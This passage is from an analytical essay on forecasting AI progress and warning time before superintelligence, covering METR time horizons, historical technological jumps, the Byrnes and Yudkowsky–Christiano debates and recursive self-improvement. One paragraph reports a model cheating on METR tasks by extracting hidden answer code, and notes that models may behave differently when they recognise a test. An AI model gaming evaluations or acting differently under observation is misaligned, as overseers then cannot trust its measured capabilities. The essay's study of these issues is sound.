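Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, so the two measures give roughly the same pace. That agreement offers limited reassurance, because both measures depend heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check.

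### How far away is a month of work?

Suppose a government decides it must be ready before AI systems can do a month of skilled work on their own. Going from 16 hours of work to a month, or 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. Counting from March 2026, the government has about 10 months, until January 2027, if each doubling takes 89 days. It has 13.5 months if each doubling takes four months, and 22 months, until early 2028, if each takes 196 days.

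The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table gives the wait in months for each combination.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 13 | 17 | 28 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 | 13.5 | 22 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The estimated dates range from August 2026 to the middle of 2028. The earliest have already passed, and Astra's time horizon was reportedly about a week. If a week means 40 hours, 2.1 doublings remain. At 3.6 months each, they would take until the spring of 2027, which is almost the same date as the middle of the table gives. METR changed its tasks between the two readings, and half a year is a short test, but a planner who used this method in March would have been roughly right so far.

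But a model that fails half the time may be of little use. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, a difference of two doublings. At one doubling every four months, 80% reliability on month-long tasks would therefore come about eight months after 50% reliability.

The trend could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been boosting it by moving a rising share of their compute into reinforcement learning, and that boost fades once the share is large. The November reading shows no sign of slowing yet.

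### No known level marks superintelligence

The extrapolation gives a date because the government in the example chose a target, but nobody knows which target to choose for superintelligence. The next table changes only the target, keeping the starting point at 16 hours and the doubling time at four months.

| Target | Human working time | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work | 167 hours | 3.4 | Spring 2027 |
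| A year of work | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | Summer 2028 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 hours | 12.3 | Spring 2030 |
| 10,000 experts for ten years | 200 million hours | 23.6 | Early 2034 |

The last row is a crude version of Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. The dates in this table are nearly seven years apart, even though every row uses the same starting point and pace. In the first table, uncertainty about those two inputs moved the date for a month of work by only about two years. Better measurements would narrow the range of dates in the first table but not in the second.

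Even the last row may be the wrong target. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Much of what 10,000 experts do can be divided in the same way, so their hours don't add up to one long task. A much shorter horizon might also be enough if AI systems could use it to improve themselves. And if a system could do any task a person can do, however long, its success rate would never fall to 50% and it would have no finite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant pace always stays finite, so if such a system is coming, the doublings have to come faster at some point.

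It is hard to tell from the data whether AI progress will stay steady or accelerate. METR found in March 2025 that steady doubling described its results much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, several curves that steepen over time made good predictions, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't pin down a precise growth rate. The forecast date for any distant level of capability therefore depends heavily on which curve the forecaster picks.

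The index has the same problem. At 14 points a year, it would reach 200 around the start of 2029, but nobody can say what a model with that score could do. Ho and colleagues concede that the meaning of their scores is unclear. The units are also partly arbitrary, since doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would fit the data equally well.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a good vertical axis. Unlike degrees Celsius, benchmark points don't always represent equal increases in what they measure. For a sufficiently valuable task, such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters far more than any later gain. On this view, a benchmark can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. This may be too strong for the time horizon, which has a natural unit, but an extra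 hour doesn't always mean the same amount of extra danger either.

The missing ability may also be one that the chart hardly measures, such as judgement. METR's November tests included work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who considers judgement essential to superintelligence could see the time horizon reach a year and still think superintelligence was far away.

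The tasks models can complete are also shorter in ordinary work. From company data, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. A constant ratio of 33 would delay the forecast by only five doublings, or about 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case no fixed correction would work. However, his figure for OpenAI includes his own adjustments, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

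### When the tests stop working

METR can only estimate a model's horizon if the model fails some of the tasks. As models improve, they fail fewer tasks, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released only two months earlier, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical accident. From May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

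Harder tasks are expensive to make. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. Doing the same for month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, about eight years of one person's work, and could cost around five million dollars.

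Money could solve that problem, but it can't as easily shorten the time that measurement takes. If a task takes a person four months, METR needs at least four months to time it, and the horizon may have doubled by then. For tasks longer than that, anyone who insists on real human timings will always be measuring older models. Testing also takes a week or two for each model, and METR doesn't test them all. In August 2026, the newest model on its public chart was still Mythos Preview, which METR had added on 8 May.

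The choice of tasks affects the result too. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and has found that models do worse on messy ones.

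Errors in the human times affect estimates of AI time horizons more than estimates of how fast they grow. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertain timings and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the timings, as large as the typical difference between two people, could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months, which is tolerable for someone planning years ahead. A remaining untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

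Cheating is a more serious problem. METR defines it as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids to score better. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures rather than successes lowers the horizon, and the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated them.

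The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings or 18 months of progress. On one reading the model was behind Mythos Preview, and on another it could already do more than a month of work. No statistical method can show which reading is right, because that depends on whether a model that cheats could also have solved the task honestly. Models can also increasingly tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a model may behave differently when tested.

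### Changes of pace show up late

A countdown based on a trend is reliable only while the trend lasts, so it matters how soon anyone would notice a change. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress that suddenly doubled in speed, their method detected the change within two or three months with moderate noise in the scores. An eightfold increase in noise, from half that level to four times that level, made detection take about four times as long. The method also raised many false alarms, as described earlier.

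With real data, the detector identified the April 2024 change only when the researchers ran it in late 2025, about a year and a half later. Part of that delay was because nobody had run the method before. Even then, the detector would not have reported an acceleration, because progress after the break was 1.95 times as fast as before and the researchers had set the threshold at a factor of two.

Epoch AI's 2026 comparison also found an acceleration on three of its four measures. Two separate lines usually fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not trained models for such conditions or because there was too little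 early data to reveal one. Two years after the apparent acceleration, it was still unclear how general the change had been.

In a more recent example, which involved secrecy as well as statistics, the public learned of faster progress at Anthropic about a year after it began. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that capabilities at the company were improving faster than before. Scores on the company's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

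Outsiders could hardly have established sooner that the acceleration was lasting, because the case for it depended on models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Even Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one.

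A year's delay in detecting faster progress can use up all the warning time. Suppose officials expect AI to reach a dangerous level in 24 months, and the pace of progress doubles the next day. Twelve months later, statisticians confirm the acceleration and officials revise their forecast. By then AI has already reached that level, because 12 months at the doubled pace brings as much progress as 24 months at the old one.

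### No single step looks decisive

Even if everyone measured gradual progress perfectly, it would still be hard to say which release should raise the alarm. If the horizon doubles every four months and a new leading model appears every two, each model's horizon is about 41% longer than the last one's. In practice, a step that size is also well within the error of a single measurement. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. An official who asks after each release whether this model changes everything will usually have good grounds to say no, and could say no six times in a year while the horizon grew eightfold.

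Waiting for one more release is also easy to justify each time, because preparing costs money from this year's budget and the extra risk from two months' delay looks small. Each decision to wait may be reasonable taken alone, but together they can still be a serious mistake. In Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room, by contrast, people misjudge a danger because the others look calm.

Gradual progress has the advantage of giving people many chances to change their minds. Someone unconvinced by a horizon of four hours may be convinced by one of 40, and Grace's account of how concern spreads would predict something like this. But a steady rise does not determine when concern should turn into action, so people would have to agree on a point beforehand, as Grace suggests.

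### Whether a rough range is enough

A defender of the trend could reply that planners rarely need an exact date. Engineers build flood defences without knowing the year of the next flood, and a government that knew superintelligence was probably between five and ten years away would know enough to plan. This is a good reply if the range is that narrow.

Forecasters' actual estimates are much further apart, even for AGI. In *METR Time Horizons*, the pace of early 2026 suggests a median of three years, or around 2029. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for a more demanding version. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.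 These two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%.

Some of the spread comes from definitions. The institute sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts may also be too cautious, since the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But all these forecasters could see the same public charts, and their medians still differ by about two decades. More precise measurements of the same trends would probably not bring them into agreement, because much of their disagreement is about what the trends mean.

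How much this matters depends on what the government is planning. Suppose an official thinks AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2050, with each year equally likely. A programme to train people to test AI systems takes five years. If she starts it at the beginning of 2027, there is a 14% chance that AGI arrives before the programme finishes. If she first waits five years for better evidence, the chance is 36%. She can see the value of starting early without knowing the date, because the earliest years in her range come before the programme could finish.

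A temporary halt to development is harder to plan when a dangerous system could arrive at any point in a range of two decades. Suppose a government could persuade companies to stop only once, for one year. The halt would be most useful shortly before the dangerous system arrived, when researchers could study models much like it, but the government would have little idea when that was.

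## What warning a breakthrough would give

A forecast based on time horizons or benchmark scores assumes that progress will continue at roughly its recent pace. A large enough breakthrough would make the forecast wrong, perhaps before anyone knew to revise it. Other technologies have sometimes jumped this way, and their history gives a rough idea of how often such jumps happen and how much warning people had.

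### How often technologies jump

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden jumps in historical trends. They collected about ninety suggestions from places such as Facebook, Quora and a public bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs that rose abruptly (AI Impacts, 2019). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends, including ship size and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

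AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early it came. In its example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Under this rule, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once has not jumped. A jump of 100 years or more counts as large, and it counts as robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

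Grace found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. The oldest is the Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC. The table shows five of the others, with AI Impacts' estimates of the size of each jump.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
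| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

These sizes depend heavily on the curve the researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern, another of the ten, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But warship sizes had been following a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

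Of the trends studied, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound for similar trends. It is not a base rate, because the researchers deliberately chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped.

Even as an upper bound, the historical rate of large jumps is hard to turn into a forecast for AI. Averaged over all the years studied, each trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% over a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If AI set 50 new records in a decade and each had that chance of being a jump, the probability of at least one jump would be about 51%. The two estimates differ so much because some historical trends went centuries with hardly any new records, whereas AI sets several a year.

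A century of progress is also too long a measure for such a fast-moving field. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, a jump of three years of progress at once would take the time horizon from one working week to about 20 years of work. AI Impacts would not have counted that as even a moderate jump, because its minimum for one is ten years of progress.

There is reason to expect jumps to be uncommon when many people are working hard on the same goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that overall progress usually combines progress on many smaller problems, so a leap on one of them has a limited effect. Suppose ten components each contribute one unit of performance, and one suddenly becomes ten times better. The total less than doubles, from 10 to 19. The argument is weaker if the components can't substitute for each other, because then nothing may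 work until the last one is in place. The paper also acknowledges that a large enough paradigm shift could replace the old set of problems with a new one.

Grace's data partly fit this argument. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for other measures. She suggests that jumps may be more common in things people care less about. If so, there could be a jump in some dangerous ability that no developer is trying to improve, even while the general usefulness of AI rises smoothly.

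The study included two AI trends, and neither jumped by the study's standards. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. A breakthrough can therefore look modest on a chart when it first appears.

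A jump may be followed by faster progress. In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning that faster progress is coming.

### Jumps that people could have foreseen

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, kilogram for kilogram, to about twice as powerful, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is another 11.1 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates about 7,000 years, and other ways of drawing the trend give more than 3,000.

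Nobody could have predicted this by extending the trend in explosives, because the bomb used a different source of energy. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, explains that nuclear energy is typically about a hundred thousand times more concentrated than chemical energy, and that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to start. She concludes that even the least effective nuclear weapon possible would have been far stronger than any earlier explosive, so no weak early version could have alerted people. A reader of her article disagreed, pointing out that a bomb made from lower-grade plutonium can fizzle, producing a much smaller explosion. Grace may therefore overstate how far physics ruled out a weak bomb, but the Americans had little reason to build one.

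The warning that did exist came from physics. Researchers mostly came to think nuclear weapons were plausible from about 1939, which gave people who followed the subject around six years' warning. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years earlier, even physicists did not generally think such weapons were possible.

Tracking the cost of explosive power would not have helped either. AI Impacts estimates that making one more early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. The change in cost became obvious only after nuclear weapons existed. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 they had become about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the number of people they could kill.

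The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was much easier to foresee. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a crossing required about 1,600 miles. Planes gradually became faster and flew further over the next 16 years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who plotted the speed and range of planes could have seen this coming, and the Daily Mail had already offered a prize for it.

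The intercontinental missile was a similar case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be moving very fast when its engines stop. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of about 7,000 knots. The previous record in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, so a forecaster could have worked out that the first rocket able to cross the ocean would break the speed record by a huge margin, and estimated when.

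In both cases, the jump happened because one steadily improving quantity passed a threshold in another. AI has similar jumps, as when a 100-step job suddenly becomes feasible because the error rate per step has fallen. Forecasters can predict these jumps if they know what to measure. A new way of learning might be more like nuclear fission, because nobody can plot an equivalent of range for a method that doesn't exist yet.

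Superconductors fall in between. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 a new ceramic reached that limit. This was only 26 years ahead of the trend, but the material was surprising, and specialists had reason to think that related ones might do better. One of them passed 90 kelvin the following year, so the first discovery gave specialists only about a year of useful warning.

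### Measuring the arrival of reasoning models

The same method works on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and by June 2024 the best score was 130.0. In September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 135.9. The index had risen 4.2 points in the 15 months to June. At that rate, the next 5.9 points would have taken 21 months. They took three, so the jump put the index 18 months ahead of its earlier trend. The 18-month figure is calculated here from Epoch AI's scores; Epoch AI does not report it.

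The answer depends heavily on the earlier rate, which comes from just two readings. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the recent trend, a rise of 5.9 points takes five months, and the jump shrinks to two months. AI Impacts' method uses only data from before the event, so a year and a half is the right answer by that method. The jump looks much smaller in hindsight because progress stayed fast afterwards. A forecaster would have done well to treat o1-preview as a sign of faster progress, since treating it as a single lucky step would have meant underestimating the next two years. The acceleration may have begun before o1, however.

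If this is typical of successful AI inventions, a breakthrough may be large enough to make a forecast for the next year wrong while leaving longer-range planning useful. One example is not enough to show that the next breakthrough will be as small.

### A discovery with the same chance every year

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a missing insight, that superintelligence needs one discovery with a 5% chance of being made in any year. The average wait is 20 years, and the expected remaining wait is still 20 years on the day before the discovery. The chance that the discovery takes more than n years is 0.95^n, so it has a 23% chance of coming within five years and about an even chance of coming within 14. After ten years without success, the chance of waiting more than another n years is still 0.95^n, because 0.95^(10 + n) divided by 0.95^10 is 0.95^n.

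Real forecasters don't know the odds, which can make things worse. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of a discovery is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, an average of 5.5%. After ten years with no discovery, she should think 1% more likely, and her average falls to 3.5%. Her reasoning is correct, but it makes her less worried each year until the discovery happens.

The chance may also rise over time. A researcher replying to an online essay by Byrnes estimated that a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. As the price falls, more people can afford to test unusual ideas on that scale. If the yearly chance started at 2% and doubled every three years, the chance of the discovery within 12 years would be 62%, compared with 22% if the yearly chance stayed at 2%. A government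 could learn something about the level of danger by following the price of experiments and the number of people doing them, but it wouldn't learn the date of the discovery.

So if the discovery itself is unforeseeable, nearly all of the usable warning has to come from the time between the discovery and superintelligence.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

Byrnes expects a breakthrough to give very little warning of superintelligence. He thinks someone will probably find a learning method more like the brain's within 5 to 25 years, although he is not confident about the dates. Once a system based on it does something impressive that points towards AGI, he expects superintelligence to need at most about 30 person-years of further research, which fifteen people could do in two years. He expects the gap to last between zero and two years, and doesn't rule out a single training run producing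 both the impressive result and superintelligence in the same week.

Language models learn by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly, long before they can do everything a person can. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would lack this short cut and would have to work things out for itself from the beginning. He argues that any flaw serious enough to keep it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from doing anything impressive. He compares it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person took a great deal of work, but making it far better than any person took little more.

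He also thinks developers could improve a working system in obvious ways, by making it larger, running it faster and letting copies share what they learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look it up in the enormous literature on the brain.

On this account, a breakthrough would give little warning. A new method attracts attention and money only when it can do something language models can't, and until then it is one obscure research topic among many. So as language models get better, a rival method has to be more capable before anyone outside its field notices it. Progress in language models could therefore reduce the warning before a breakthrough from a different method.

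Byrnes accepts that hugely profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier. His counterexamples include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. They show that an idea can go undiscovered for a long time, although only the chain reaction led to anything as abrupt as what he expects for AI.

### Why others expect weaker versions first

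Several researchers who answered Byrnes agreed that a new method could be important but doubted that it would arrive so fully developed. One expected its first versions to be inefficient and to need very large data centres. This critic argued that well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody would have used a much bigger machine to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. Developers would also combine early versions with language models, so the gains would appear as part of existing trends, perhaps making them steeper.

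The same critic pointed out that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from that core to current systems took years of research. AlphaZero's predecessors also took a while to surpass human players. The critic estimated that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

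Another reply appealed to evolution, which can only keep a change that is useful straight away. If evolution built the human brain through many useful steps, engineers should also find partial versions that work. A third person answered that inventors improved the steam engine gradually from cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in. The same could happen to researchers who copy the brain. This is a reasonable answer to the argument from evolution, but it doesn't make a sudden success likely, since engineers can also build cruder working systems of their own instead of copying the brain.

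*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues more broadly that new general-purpose technologies have always started out crude and expensive, and that improving them and building their supply chains took time. This is good evidence about steam power and electricity, but it is less clearly relevant to a method that a company could install as software on machines it already owns.

Byrnes replies to most of these points that the weak versions will exist but won't impress anyone, because they will do nothing that language models can't. The two sides are closer than they first appear, since both expect weaker versions. They disagree mainly about how long those versions would be good enough to be noticed but not yet superintelligent.

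### The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the same thing before language models were widely used. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. If he is right, AI will have changed the world unmistakably before superintelligence arrives.

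Christiano reasons that someone will always build a slightly worse system first. If a company can raise a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier another company could have profited from spending half as much on a weaker one that would still transform the world. He also expected the whole industry to be spending enormous amounts by then, so there would be few cheap improvements left for one group to find alone.

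Yudkowsky accepted that there will be earlier systems, but not that they will have proportionate effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution didn't select animals for usefulness, whereas companies try to make AI useful, so usefulness could jump in evolution without jumping in AI.

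One of Yudkowsky's examples was the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. If each atom that splits causes an average of 0.999 further splits, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 rounds it is about 22,000 times weaker. If the average is 1.001, it is about 22,000 times stronger, so a tiny change in the reactor has an enormous effect. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against confusing this example with the jump in the power of explosives. The reactor is an analogy for a process that feeds on itself, such as AI improving AI, and the history of explosives is little evidence about whether AI will behave that way.

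Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about Go. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo combined mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in how well computers played. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the break, and said so again in a later conversation with him and Cotra. Christiano attributed much of the progress to the arrival of a large, well-funded team in a field where efforts had usually been small, and he expected less room for such surprises in a field that had already attracted huge investment. In another exchange, they discussed EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI.

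So far, language models have developed more as Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with a large effect on programming well before superintelligence. Since then, the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, has risen fairly steadily, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. World output is growing much more slowly than 19% a year, but Christiano's prediction allows for that growth to come later.

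This success is weaker evidence about a new method. By Christiano's reasoning, surprises are most likely where people have spent little, and most of the money now goes to language models. If a neglected method suddenly looked promising, companies could multiply its funding within months, much as DeepMind did for Go. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger as a case for gradual progress along the current route than as a reply to Byrnes.

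### Who would know about the discovery

A large company that found a better method would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders already can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra uses a new way of learning. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. In that case, the company's staff might have months of warning while everyone else had none.

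People can miss a discovery even when nobody keeps it secret. Byrnes expects the crucial work to come from researchers who test ideas on small models and publish their results and code. But readers would have to know which of many thousands of papers mattered. The transformer was described publicly in 2017, when hardly anyone could have known how important it would become.

Publishing the method would warn everyone, but it would also start a race and leave less time to act on the warning. Byrnes believes a human-level system needs so little compute that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one as soon as the method was known. The only realistic way he sees to slow down deliberately is for one group with a long lead to keep the method secret and use its lead for testing. That would leave the public unwarned, and he expects it to gain months rather than years.

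### Chips that companies already own

After physicists realised that an atomic bomb was possible, the United States still had to make the material for it. About 90% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, went on factories and producing uranium and plutonium. This work took years, and its scale made it hard to hide completely. A company with a new AI method might not have to build anything, because its data centres would already be full of chips for training and running language models.

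How much difference this makes depends on how efficient the method is at first. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system would take about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A single 10^26 FLOP run, roughly the scale of today's largest, uses 5,000 times as much. Byrnes's critic expected that surpassing the best humans would take 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching human level. If Byrnes's guess is right, the chips to supply that compute already exist, so needing it would cause no delay.

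The critic instead suggested that early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Other replies put that lifetime figure at around 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would bring the total to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Only a few companies could attempt a run that large, and further progress would have to wait for better methods or more chips. The two estimates differ by a factor of 15,000, and no experiment can yet show which is more accurate, because nobody has the method.

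A new method may also run less well on existing chips than the transformer does, and a very different design might need different hardware. Byrnes thinks researchers would solve this problem while the method was still obscure, because they wouldn't want to wait a year for an experiment to finish.

Chips also matter after training, because a company that had trained one human-level system could run many copies of it at once. Byrnes thinks the world may already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies, though his figure depends on the same uncertain estimate of how much a brain computes. If the figure is even roughly right, the system could go from a laboratory result to a very large workforce without the years of construction that usually separate an invention from its effects.

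The stock of chips is also growing. If the largest training runs keep using about five times as much compute each year, a method discovered three years from now could draw on about 125 times as much as one discovered today. Unless the growth stops, a late breakthrough would probably leave less time before superintelligence than an early one.

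## AI that does AI research as a warning signal

An AI system could also make the missing discovery itself. If developers reached such a system by scaling known methods, progress might look gradual for years and then speed up as the newest models began producing new methods. In the earlier example, researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding the one insight that superintelligence needs. If AI let them make ten times as many independent attempts, the chance would rise to 40% a year, and the average wait would fall from 20 years to two and a half. People with access to the right figures could see the research effort growing, though they could not foresee the discovery any better than before.

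Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Some people reserve the term for a system that designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic considers three futures possible, according to The Decoder. The trend could stall, AI could multiply what a company's staff can do while people still choose the direction, or AI could take over the whole process. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path.

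### How the loop works

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step loop. Research effort produces better algorithms, which make a model more capable for the same training compute. The more capable model then adds to the research effort, for example by writing code or running experiments.

The loop has to overcome the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating, even with no extra staff or chips, if:

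ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves. Ȧ is the speed at which A improves, and C is the capability of the models. The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on the speed of new ones. The second is the effect past discoveries have on that speed by making models more capable.

Suppose the first term is 0.4 and the loop adds 0.5, for a total of 0.9. When A doubles, Ȧ rises by a factor of only 2^0.9, or 1.87, so the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 7% and the next doubling takes longer. If the loop adds 0.7 instead, Ȧ rises by a factor of 2.14, the growth rate increases by about 7%, and the next doubling comes sooner. As in Yudkowsky's reactor example, moving the total from slightly below 1 to slightly above it leads to a very different outcome.

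In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term is well below 1, so they need more and more research effort to keep up the same pace. Full automation of AI research would therefore not guarantee runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that a machine able to design better machines might not lead to an intelligence explosion if each discovery makes the next one hard enough, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Progress could also accelerate greatly without full automation, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking in a risk report that February.

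If progress did keep accelerating, the time left to respond could shrink quickly. In an extreme case, the first year's worth of progress takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten years' worth would then take just under 24 months. Someone who waited for the second year's worth to confirm the speed-up would be 18 months in, with about six months left.

### How strong the loop is now

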